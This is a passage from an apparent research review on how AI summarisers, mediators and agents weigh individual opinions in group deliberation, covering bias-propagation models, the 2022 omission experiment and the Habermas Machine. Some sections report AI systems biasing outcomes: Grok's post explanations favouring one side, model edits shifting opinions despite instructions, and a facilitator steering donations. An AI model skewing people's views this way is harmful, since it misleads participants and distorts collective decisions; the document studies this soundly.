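xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

At each step, person i mixes their original opinion xᵢ(0) with the opinions they see from others. λᵢ is how stubborn they are, and Wᵢⱼ is how much attention they pay to person j. The AI edits each opinion before anyone sees it:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

The edit pulls every opinion towards a fixed point ν, and the pull is stronger when m is smaller. The effect is like giving everyone an invisible neighbour who never changes their mind. If all people are equally stubborn, and each exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single edit times

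(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

For example, if the average opinion starts at 0.4, with ν = 0.7, m = 0.8 and λ = 0.3, one round of editing moves the average by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6, so the final shift is about 0.095. Simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users used biases estimated from Gemma's edits of posts on abortion, with 60% of users relying on the AI. The final shift was up to 8.9 times the shift from one edit.

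These are simulations, and the study didn't measure whether any real person changed their mind. The effect may also vary between groups. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 discussions with language models playing all the participants, and found that neutral AI advice had more effect in groups of similar participants than in mixed ones.

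A group summary doesn't usually pass opinions back and forth like this. Even so, a consistent bias is more dangerous than a random error of the same size, because averaging doesn't cancel it. Suppose an aggregator misreads each of 1,000 comments by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, and also shifts every comment by 0.05 towards the closure. Averaging shrinks the random part to 0.2/√1,000, or about 0.006, but leaves the 0.05 unchanged. Summarising in layers increases the bias. If each layer gives the model's own position ν a weight of 10%, three layers give it a total weight of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

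The formula for f also lets an auditor measure the bias by swapping one group for another. Suppose a group with an average stance of 0.6 gets a summary at 0.64, and a group at −0.6 gets one at −0.32. The summaries are 0.96 apart and the groups are 1.2 apart, so m = 0.96/1.2 = 0.8. For the first group, the formula then gives 0.64 = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2ν, so ν = 0.8. The model's bias has the same effect as adding a participant who strongly supports the closure and has a fifth of the total weight. This calculation assumes that the pull is the same at every stance, so a careful auditor would check it with a third group.

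A bias of this kind can come from a single line in a prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues also recreated a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts, and tried it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's explanations supported the pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines from the prompt one at a time. When they removed the guideline telling Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant.

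### When exaggeration pays

Participants can also run perturbation tests on their own comments. Suppose five residents hold positions at −0.5, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the aggregator takes the average, 0.2. If the resident at 0.5 writes as though they were at 1, the average rises to 0.3, closer to what they want. If the resident at −0.5 responds by writing as though they were at −1, the average falls back to 0.2. Neither has gained anything, but a summary that reports how strongly people feel will make the dispute look fiercer than it is.

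No experiment seems to have measured whether exaggerating an opinion gives it more influence on what a language model writes. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) suggests that a very extreme opinion might influence the Habermas Machine more than others, and notes that the system has few safeguards against people who misrepresent their views. The closest evidence suggests the opposite, since Deas and McKeown found that models drew less on passages with either very many or very few emotionally charged words. But the charged passages may have held unusual views, and if a model restated one calmly, it would share fewer words with the passage, so Deas and McKeown's measure would count the model as drawing on it less.

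A direct test would take little work. The auditor writes Emil's objection at five strengths, from "I have some doubts" to "this will destroy my shop", and scores the summary for each. If the summary keeps shifting as the wording goes beyond what Emil sincerely believes, he can gain influence by exaggerating.

Publishing influence scores would show people how to change their comments to gain influence. Residents who saw that Emil's comment moved the summary by 0.4 and Amir's by 0.1 might conclude that taking an extreme position would give them more influence. If the council also published its aggregator so that anyone could check it, a resident could try 50 versions of a comment and submit the one with the largest effect.

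### Defences and what they cost

A median is much harder to manipulate than an average. In the example with five residents, the median is 0.2, and it stays there when the resident at 0.5 claims to be at 1. But it also ignores sincere strong feeling. If 100 disabled residents among 5,000 all moved from mild to total opposition, the median might not move at all. Tessler and colleagues mention a broader family of "robust" voting methods that are less sensitive to outliers and errors. But a small minority with an unusual but honest view can look just like an outlier.

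Rankings limit the effect of exaggeration when a system chooses between drafts, because a passionate first choice counts no more than a mild one. They don't limit it in earlier steps. In the Habermas Machine, an exaggerated comment can still change the predicted ranking, and the comment is also given to the model that writes the drafts.

A model could also rewrite every comment in neutral language before passing it to the aggregator. This would hide dialect and heated wording, but the rewriting can introduce bias. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), model revisions of essays increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, while human revisions changed little. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that model edits shifted opinions despite instructions to preserve them. A council that used one model to rewrite 5,000 comments could give them all the same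 bias.

Removing names and occupations prevents discrimination based on them, but it is laborious. Kim and colleagues planned to check 10% to 15% of their automatic redactions by hand, but found so many problems that they reviewed every comment. Redaction can also remove relevant evidence, such as the fact that Dora drives an ambulance, which the summary should probably mention.

A council can limit duplicates by verifying authors and merging near-identical texts. Verification discourages people who need anonymity, and merging can lose a sentence that someone added to a form letter, which may be where a semantic minority view appears. *REFER* (2025) describes prompts that tell a model to count how often each opinion occurs, compare the summary with the counts, and revise it where they differ. This should stop one vivid comment from dominating, but it gives very little weight to a point that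 only one person made, and it makes flooding more effective if the counts include copies.

Shuffling the comments is the easiest defence. It prevents the same group from benefiting every time, though any single summary is still unfair because somebody's comment has to come first. Summarizing several shuffles and keeping only the claims that recur would reduce the effect of chance. It would also make Dora's point more likely to be dropped, since a claim that rests on one comment is more likely to appear in only some runs.

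To limit gaming, the council could publish influence scores only for large groups, and give individuals their own scores after the consultation closes. But by the time Emil learned that the aggregator had ignored his contribution, it would be too late to change the summary.

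## The experiment that secretly omitted some participants' opinions

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues tested whether people mind when a summary leaves out their comments, which comparing two versions of the summary doesn't show. They asked people to rate statements written without their opinions and didn't tell them about the omission.

### Sixteen drafts and a predicted vote

The researchers recruited people in the UK online and put them in groups of four or five. Each group answered four political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. For each question, participants had five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words.

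The aggregator consisted of two models, both built from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The first wrote 16 draft statements, reading the opinions in a new random order each time. The researchers had trained it further on 3,880 earlier statements that participants had rated highly for quality. The second, a reward model, read one person's opinion and one draft and predicted how much that person would agree. The researchers had trained it on 10,434 pairs of statements in which a participant clearly agreed with one more than the other. In the main version, the system showed the group the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

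Participants used seven-point scales to rate each statement's quality and how much they agreed with it. They rated every statement twice, and the researchers excluded anyone whose two sets of ratings differed too much. This left 1,164 of the 1,687 people in the evaluation data, according to Bakker and colleagues' appendix.

Slides from a 2023 talk on the work of Bakker and colleagues include an example about speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes and wastes fuel. Another thought the limits were mainly fine, and a third wanted to reduce only some of the lower ones. The resulting statement says the current limits are appropriate but recommends teaching people about fuel efficiency and pollution. It includes the first participant's reasons, so it might get a high coverage score, but it rejects the lower limits those reasons were meant to support.

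### What omitted participants thought of the result

For one analysis, the researchers gave the system only three or four of a group's five opinions. All five people rated the statement, and none of them knew that any opinions were missing. On average, people whose opinions were omitted rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than those whose opinions were included (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.25).

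The gap in agreement is evidence that the statements reflected the views of the particular people whose opinions the model had read. If the model had ignored those opinions and written something pleasant about road safety that almost anyone would accept, omitted members would have agreed with it as much as everyone else did.

Omitted members found the statements about as well written as other members did, but agreed with the statements less. This makes it less likely that they were simply harsher raters, who would probably have given lower marks for quality too.

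The evidence suggests that the two gaps differ, even though their intervals overlap slightly. The intervals imply standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.08. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.37 between them would have a standard error of about 0.15, putting it 2.4 standard errors from zero. People who like a statement probably tend to rate it higher on both scales, which would make the standard error smaller and the evidence somewhat stronger.

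The effect is moderate, about half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree", so a typical omitted member didn't go from supporting a statement to opposing it. As with leave-one-out tests, a small loss may only mean that other members made the same points or that the model would have included those points anyway.

### Whether minorities lost more

Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how the researchers chose whom to omit. If they chose at random, omitted and included members would have been alike on average, and the omission would be the natural explanation for the gap. Otherwise, the two groups might have differed from the start.

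The experiment also accidentally left out the opinion of anyone who didn't finish writing within five minutes. People who run out of time may have less settled views or find writing harder, and either could affect how they rate a statement. It is unclear whether the analysis counted these participants as omitted.

The paper also doesn't report whether members of a minority lost more than others. The average gap would be 0.47 if everyone lost 0.47 points, but also if one person in five lost 2.35 points and the others lost nothing.

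Averaging positions would by itself produce unequal losses. Among the five Mill Street residents, Emil is at −1 and his four neighbours are at +1. If a person's disagreement is their distance from the summary, and the aggregator omits one person at random and averages the other four positions, the expected losses are as follows.

| Person | Disagreement if omitted | Average disagreement if included | Loss from omission |
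|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Each neighbour | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Average of all five | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Reporting only the average loss of 0.2 would hide that Emil's loss is four times as large as each neighbour's. The design also slightly exaggerates how much people would lose if a full group's summary left them out, because one person has a quarter of the weight among four people but only a fifth among five.

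The researchers had the data to look for such differences, because participants rated a plain statement of the proposal, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", before rating any drafts. These ratings show who was in the minority. In one of the study's main evaluations, groups had at least one dissenter on 50.6% of the questions. If the omission analysis had the same mix, and omission caused no loss in groups that already agreed, the average loss in divided groups would have been about 0.93 points.

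One sample statement in the appendix is almost a copy of the third participant's opinion. This shows that members of the same group could have very unequal influence on the wording, though a single example doesn't show how often this happened.

### Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference

The researchers also tested whether changing how the system combined the predictions could make it favour the least satisfied member. They had it choose statements by each of three rules: the utilitarian rule (the highest average score), the Rawlsian rule (the highest minimum score) and an intermediate rule that multiplies the scores.

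The researchers then computed all three kinds of welfare from the agreement ratings that participants actually gave. None of the rules scored highest on the kind of welfare it was meant to maximize. In the only difference distinguishable from chance, the least satisfied members were happier with the utilitarian choices than with the Rawlsian ones, which is the opposite of the expected result.

The researchers suggest that the utilitarian rule already raised low scores so much that the three rules had similar effects. This is plausible because all 16 drafts came from the same model and the same opinions, so a draft that most people love and one person hates may be rare. If one draft is best for both the average member and the least satisfied one, every rule will select it.

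Prediction errors could explain why the Rawlsian rule did worse. The utilitarian rule averages everyone's predicted score, so some of the errors cancel, whereas the Rawlsian rule uses only the lowest one. Suppose five people would all give a draft the same score, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The average of the five predictions then has a standard deviation of 0.45 points, while the lowest has one of 0.67. The lowest prediction is also about 1.2 points too low on average, so one bad prediction can make the rule reject a good draft.

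Choosing among drafts by predicted agreement helped, though the formula for combining the predictions made no detectable difference. In divided groups, the fine-tuned model got at least mild agreement from every member 31.9% of the time without selection, and 40.8% of the time when it chose among 16 drafts by the utilitarian rule.

This is a problem for the claim that a council can set the fairness of its aggregator by choosing a function. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2022 system, call the aggregation step "a transparent lever" for controlling how a statement represents different perspectives, and add that adjusting it could amplify minority voices. They describe the 2022 welfare functions but don't mention that changing them had no reliable effect. Their claim is about what is possible in principle, and it also covers voting rules based on rankings, which the 2022 experiment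 didn't test. But the fact that anyone can inspect a formula doesn't show that a minority will be happier with the result.

The function might matter more if it guided the writing instead of only the final choice. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* tested this with beam search, in which a model extends several partial statements at once. At each step, the method keeps the ones that best suit the least satisfied participant. The paper measures a participant's dissatisfaction by perplexity, which is higher when a model told to express that person's opinion assigns the statement's words lower probability. A perplexity of 3 means that, on average, predicting the next word or word fragment was as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely ones.

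Beam search achieved an average perplexity of 2.87 for the least satisfied participant, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of four complete drafts. The same paper used real people's opinions on three questions, but a model judged the statements in their place. Beam search also optimised the same score the researchers used to evaluate it. It is unknown whether real dissenters would prefer its statements.

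### How far the 2022 result carries over

The omission analysis measured influence through people's endorsement of the summary, so it would miss any influence that didn't change how much they agreed with it. If Emil disliked the summary equally with and without the sentence about his shop, the experiment would show no effect.

An effect is also unusually easy to detect in groups of five. If the loss shrank with group size as it does under plain averaging, it would be only about 0.002 points in a group of 1,000, and detecting it would take roughly 40,000 times as many ratings. Technical limits on group size have mostly gone. Tessler and colleagues estimate that the amount of text the leading models can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

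Current models are far more capable than Chinchilla, but the gap could be larger or smaller with them. A better model might use each opinion more precisely, which would widen the gap. It might also be better at guessing what a missing person would have said, which would narrow the gap without making the process any fairer. Training for the task also made a large difference in 2022, when a fine-tuned version with only 1.4 billion parameters beat the untuned 70-billion-parameter model in about three quarters of comparisons. A current chatbot with a simple prompt may therefore behave differently from a specially trained system.

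No one seems to have directly replicated the omission test. The closest follow-up is in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the successor to the 2022 system. In one experiment, 245 people in 50 groups criticised a first statement and then ranked revised ones. The system had read the group's critiques before writing some of the revisions, but not others. Groups preferred the revisions written with their critiques, even after the researchers accounted for length. This shows that the critiques mattered collectively, but not whether each member's critique mattered, because the system saw either all of the group's critiques or none.

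### Repeating the test with current models

A new version of the experiment could compare how each person rates statements written with and without their opinion. Five people write their opinions, and the aggregator produces six statements, one from all five opinions and five that each omit a different person's. Everyone rates all six in random order, without knowing which is which. If Emil gives 5 to the full statement, 3 to the one without his opinion, and an average of 4.8 to those that omit someone else's, omitting his opinion lowers his rating by about two points, and only about 0.2 of that comes from the model having one fewer opinion to read. A second statement from all five opinions would show how much ratings vary when the opinions stay the same.

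The experiment would still work if the researchers told participants beforehand that some statements omit someone's opinion, as long as they didn't reveal whose opinion was missing from which statement.

To find out whether minorities lose more, the researchers would recruit groups that split four to one. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, and each group discusses one question, they would need about 120 groups, or 600 people, to have a 90% chance of detecting a half-point difference between dissenters and majority members. That is easily feasible, since the 2022 project involved 746 groups in total. To study semantic minorities, someone would have to identify the participants who made a point that nobody else in their group made and analyze their losses separately.

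The researchers could also vary the two steps separately, omitting only Emil's opinion from the drafting step in some versions and only his predicted vote from the selection step in others. If he lost much more when the drafting model ignored him, a fairer voting rule would do little to help.

To test the welfare functions, researchers could ask participants to rate all 16 drafts instead of only the winners. The 2022 experiment allowed roughly one minute per draft, so this would take about 15 minutes per question. The researchers could then apply each function to people's actual ratings. If the functions still picked the same draft, the drafts were too similar for the choice of function to matter. If they picked different drafts using actual ratings but the same draft using predicted ratings, the predictions were the problem. Newer models won't necessarily predict ratings better without training.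 Tessler and colleagues report that the successor system's reward model, also built from Chinchilla, outperformed a much newer general-purpose model because it had learned from people's ratings in the same task.

Replacing the participants with language models could give misleading results, though it would be cheaper. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member a real participant's initial answer. In the comparisons designed to treat humans and models most alike, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Simulated participants who agree too easily could make an omission look harmless when the real person would have objected.

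The questions and data from the 2024 experiments are public, so researchers could run current aggregators on those opinions, omit one person at a time and measure how the text changes. They would need new participants only to find out whether people mind having their opinions left out.

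## The Habermas Machine and later experiments with AI mediators

Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, the successor to the 2022 system, in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. In their 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the machine's statements gave to dissenters, and found that the revised statements gave them somewhat more than their share. But the estimate is an average over many groups, so it could look fair even if the machine had ignored some participants completely.

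### From private opinions to a revised statement

The Habermas Machine acts as a caucus mediator, a go-between who consults each person privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept. The participants never talk to each other. Groups of about five people spend around 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and go through these steps:

1. Each person writes an opinion, which takes up to five minutes. The average length was 65 words.
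2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The Schulze method, a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
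6. Each person writes a private critique of the initial statement.
7. The system writes revised statements using the opinions, the initial statement and the critiques, and the participants rank them.
8. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Participants therefore vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election. If only one of the 16 drafts mentions Emil's shop, and the reward model underestimates how much he would like that draft, he may never see it.

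The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings. It gives each draft a score r for each person, and the probability that this person prefers draft A to draft B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If Emil's scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, the model gives a 73% probability that he prefers A. But the simulated ballot contains only his most likely ranking, so this prediction counts as much as a 99% prediction about Amir. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that the vote could take the model's confidence into account. They also report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the statements' high endorsement. The system prevented exact duplicates among the candidate statements but did not ensure that they represented a range of views.

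### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers ran 75 groups of six in which one randomly chosen member acted as mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members still preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. But the article's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, which may refer to the panel's separate rating that the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

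The groups with human mediators skipped the critique stage, so the panel compared only first drafts. Readers might have noticed more of the minority view in the machine's revised statements, which were the ones that gave minorities extra weight.

### How the researchers estimated the minority's weight

For each question, Tessler and colleagues computed embeddings of two opposite answers, one agreeing with a proposal, such as raising taxes, and one rejecting it. The line between the two embeddings is the position axis. Projecting any other text onto this line shows how far it leans towards one side. If the scale runs from −1 at "no" to +1 at "yes", the score of a text x is

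p(x) = 2 × (E(x) − E(no)) · (E(yes) − E(no)) / |E(yes) − E(no)|² − 1

where E is the embedding. Real embeddings here have 768 entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "no" is at (1, 0), "yes" is at (1, 4) and Amir's comment is at (1, 3). The dot product is 12 and the squared length is 16, so his score is 2 × 12/16 − 1 = 0.5.

The researchers then modelled the score of the group statement S as a weighted average of its members' scores:

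p(S) = Σ wᵢ p(xᵢ), with no negative weights and a total of 1

The minority's weight is the sum of its members' weights. If Emil is at −0.4, his four neighbours average 0.6 and the statement is at 0.4, his weight is (0.4 − 0.6)/(−0.4 − 0.6) = 0.2, which equals his share of the group. One statement isn't enough to determine five weights, so the researchers fitted the model to many groups at once. They did this separately for each kind of split, such as four against one, and averaged the results.

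Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones (standard error 0.03, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.30 to 0.42). The researchers explain the increase by saying that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority's position.

### A statement can lean the right way for the wrong reason

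The formula for Emil's weight resembles the one for leave-one-out tests, but it compares the statement with his neighbours' opinions instead of with a statement generated without his. If the machine ignored Emil's opinion and only moderated his neighbours' view from 0.6 to 0.4, his estimated weight would still be 0.2. The weight is therefore evidence about coverage, and it supports a conclusion about influence only if the machine doesn't moderate opinions by itself. Removing or reversing the minority's opinions would test whether it does.

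The scores are also imprecise. Participants' scores on the axis correlated at 0.64 with the positions they had stated on a rating scale, so the scores account for about 41% of the variation in stated positions. Averaging over many groups reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the embedding model put Emil at 0 instead of −0.4, perhaps because he wrote politely, his estimated weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.33 even though the statement was the same.

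A single axis also misses everything except support or opposition. In the two-dimensional example, Dora's comment could be at (3, 3), where her mention of ambulances raises the first number. Her score is 0.5, the same as Amir's, and would be the same without that mention. A statement that dropped her point could therefore have the right score. The analysis also counts her as part of the majority, because it defines a minority by whether people's ratings fall above or below neutral, so it can't detect whether the machine neglects semantic minorities.

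Even when stance minorities have a fair average influence, some of their members may have had none. Suppose ten groups of five each have one dissenter. If five of the dissenters have a weight of 0.4 and the other five have a weight of 0, the average is 0.2, which looks proportional. Similarly, two dissenters within a group of five may have a combined weight of 0.4 because the statement closely reflects one dissenter's view and leaves out the other's.

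### Revisions written without the critiques

In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They may have preferred it because it was better, or because people value a text more after working on it. The experiment with 245 people was meant to separate these explanations. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine received them for only some of the revisions.

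Groups ranked revisions higher when the revisions used their critiques, with a coefficient of 0.34 and a standard error of 0.12 after adjusting for length. If this is on the log-odds scale, as such coefficients usually are, using the critiques multiplied the odds of a higher ranking by about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 1.8. This is good evidence of influence because the researchers changed the machine's input and kept the participants' effort the same.

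However, the test covers only the group as a whole, and the article doesn't compare the minority's weight in the two sets of revisions. If the weight rose to 0.36 only when the machine was given the critiques, this would confirm the researchers' explanation, but if it rose equally in both sets, a second round of drafting would be enough to explain it.

### The statements moved towards minorities while people moved towards majorities

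Participants rated their own positions before and after the session. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, and minorities grew in 20% to 26%.

Switching was more lopsided than this difference suggests, because a majority has more members to lose. Suppose that in a group split four to one, each person has an independent 10% chance of switching sides. The majority would then grow about 7% of the time, and the minority about 31%. Since majorities grew more often than minorities, dissenters must have been considerably more likely to switch than other members.

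This is not unfair if the dissenters heard good arguments, and some evidence suggests they did. In the surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Seeing other people's opinions doesn't explain the shift by itself. In another experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their groups became no more united. In the main experiments, by contrast, the gap between the two sides' shares of the group widened by about eight percentage points on average.

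The researchers also checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, so a modest effect remains possible.

These shifts make endorsement harder to use as evidence of influence. In two thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. Emil could agree with a statement because it had come closer to his view or because his view had changed to match it. An auditor who asked for his endorsement only at the end couldn't tell which had happened.

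### The case against aiming for agreement

Several critics object to the machine's goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how inclusive it is. According to Zaghouani, Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its goal.

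In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the design overrates agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. Participants didn't choose the questions either. A language model wrote them from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed any that were likely to provoke offensive comments.

Privacy limits how participants can influence one another. In an ordinary meeting, Dora could mention the ambulances and change Amir's mind before anyone wrote a draft. With the Habermas Machine, Amir learns about the ambulances only if a statement mentions them. If the first statement leaves them out, Dora can bring them up again in her critique, but no one else can respond to her point until the machine includes it in a statement.

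The designers had anticipated some of these objections. In the 2024 article, they wrote that a statement can reflect a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process even if they disagree with parts of it. They gave a fuller answer in a paper they first presented in April 2025 and published in January 2026, though it doesn't discuss Volpe or Palomo Hernández by name. Tessler and colleagues define common ground there as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. It can include a clear account of what the group disagrees about. The machine's statements are proposals that people can criticise or reject, and they don't replace a vote or a negotiation.

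They defend privacy by arguing that people may be more honest when no one else is watching, but concede that it makes trust and empathy between participants harder to build. They suggest that human facilitators could use the machine to prepare drafts. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, takes a similar position. It calls the study's findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

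The broader definition of common ground answers the charge that the machine has to hide disagreement, but the machine may still favor statements that do, because it selects whichever draft people are likely to rank highest. "We all want ambulances to reach the clinic, but we disagree about closing the street" will win only if the group prefers it to a statement that glosses over the dispute. Someone could check the published data to see how often the winning statements mention a disagreement that was present in the opinions.

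As a remedy, Zaghouani proposes showing participants where each part of a statement came from. The system would split the statement into clauses, find the contributions most similar to each clause, and regenerate the clause without them. A participant might then learn that a clause probably came from contributions 47 and 92, with a confidence of 0.78. Zaghouani presents this as a design to be tested. Like any leave-one-out test, it could miss the influence of contributors who made the same point, unless it removed all their contributions together.

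### AI facilitators in live discussions

A facilitator that takes part in a conversation can influence people before anyone writes a summary. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide money among three charities. Each member proposed a split before and after the discussion, and the final proposals determined how $7,200 in real donations was divided.

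In the larger of two experiments, 225 groups each held three discussions. One had no facilitator, one had an AI that mainly summarised, and one had an AI that looked for problems such as hasty agreement or a silent member.

| Average | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Problem-spotting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in messages between members | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
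| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Movement towards the group's average split | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, though there was little room for improvement because more than half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because participation was about as unequal as before. The problem-spotting AI chose 251 times to invite quieter members to speak, although it may not have sent a message each time.

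This is a reason for caution about the Habermas Machine surveys, in which most participants felt they had affected the outcome. People's sense of having been included may not match their influence. Message counts are also an imperfect measure of influence, since a member can change the result with one good argument or talk throughout and persuade nobody.

The facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting AI than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers had told both to be neutral, and had told the summarising one not to suggest amounts. The transcripts show that the AI often repeated splits that members had proposed. This may explain the effect, because it could make one person's unusual proposal the starting point for everyone else. If so, a summary in the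 middle of a discussion can increase one member's influence even when the AI adds no opinion.

This analysis was exploratory. Members of a group also affect each other's choices, so a test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty of the result. A direct test would have the AI repeat a randomly chosen member's proposal and measure how far the others moved towards it.

The existing measures can't show which participants influenced which others. Parisi and colleagues describe movement towards the group's average as a measure of individual influence, but it records how much a person changed rather than that person's effect on others. In their illustration, a participant called Otter goes from a split of 65/25/10 to one of 40/60/0. If one partner had started at 40/60/0 and the other at 30/30/40, it would be fairly clear that Otter had followed the first, but the average would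 conceal this.

### Whose words survive when AI agents join the group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, did measure who moved towards whom. Over 40 rounds, 24 players described the same abstract shape. In each round, the computer paired players at random and showed them each other's descriptions with a similarity score, so that a common way of describing the shape could emerge. The researchers replaced some of the human players with AI agents that had no special role.

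For each player, they took the average embedding of the other side's descriptions in the first round, and measured how much closer to it the player's own description was at the end:

movement = (distance at the start) − (distance at the end)

| AI agents among 24 players | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
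| 8 | 0.53 | Humans |
| 12 | 0.59 | Humans |
| 18 | 0.73 | Humans |

The groups with three and 18 agents converged to a similar degree, but on different kinds of descriptions. The final descriptions used words like "rabbit" and "sit" in the groups with three agents, and words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" in those with 18. The humans in the 18-agent groups also agreed less with the final description, even though they had converged on it. Similar wording at the end of a process is therefore weak evidence that participants endorse the result.

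To find out whose words survived, Chen and colleagues listed the words that appeared in all of the last five rounds and checked who had used each one in the first few rounds after it appeared. When eight agents made up a third of the group, their contribution was 60.7%. The score adjusts for the size of each side, so equal use per player would give 50%, not 33.3%. The result means that an agent used the surviving words early on about one and a half times as often as a human did.

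The researchers made a similar calculation for ideas by grouping descriptions with similar content. In the group with eight agents, the ratio of the two scores was 0.599, which implies that the agents contributed only about 36% of the surviving ideas. With 18 agents, they contributed 100%. It therefore took fewer agents to influence the wording of the consensus than to influence its content. An audit of group summaries could also measure wording and content separately, because a participant may supply a memorable phrase for somebody else's point.

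Even if an agent was the first to use a word such as "triangle", human players might well have come up with it themselves. Comparing groups with different numbers of agents gives better evidence, but the sample sizes imply that there was only one group for each number. Conventions can depend on chance events in the first few rounds, so the exact proportions at which agents help, disrupt or dominate a group are uncertain.

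Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the eight agents to stick to their own descriptions. Final agreement fell by 9.6%, while the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words more than doubled, to 1.304. When the agents were instead told to adopt more of their partners' wording, the ratio fell to 0.342 and agreement didn't change significantly. Stubbornness seems to have given the agents more influence over content but made it harder for the group to agree. The Habermas Machine may be less vulnerable to this because its participants don't adapt to one another over repeated rounds, but someone who repeats the same demand in an opinion and a critique might still gain influence.

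### When an AI writes the contribution

Some systems now use AI to represent participants as well as to mediate. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each user has an AI agent that can write opinions and rank statements while the user is away. The agent works from a memory of earlier interviews with the user. As in the Habermas Machine, the Schulze method picks the winning statement.

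Agents wrote more similar opinions when they did not consult their users than when they first interviewed them about the topic, with an average cosine similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consultation began "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and users who agreed to an interview may have had more distinctive views. Still, Low and colleagues suspect that the model's assumptions about a topic were replacing the information it had about its users.

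A leave-one-out test would be misleading here. If Dora's agent writes a standard paragraph about road safety, removing that paragraph may change the group statement, but the change reflects the agent's influence, not Dora's. To measure her influence, an auditor would have to keep the agent, replace its memory of her with its memory of another user, and run both the agent and the aggregator again. If the group statement stays the same, Dora may have had no influence on it, even if her agent did.

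## Benchmarks that score how well each opinion is covered

Most large-scale evidence about AI group summaries concerns coverage, because a coverage score needs only an opinion and a finished summary. Researchers don't have to rerun the aggregator or call the participants back, so they can compare many models on thousands of opinions.

### Three thousand opinions and a second group of raters

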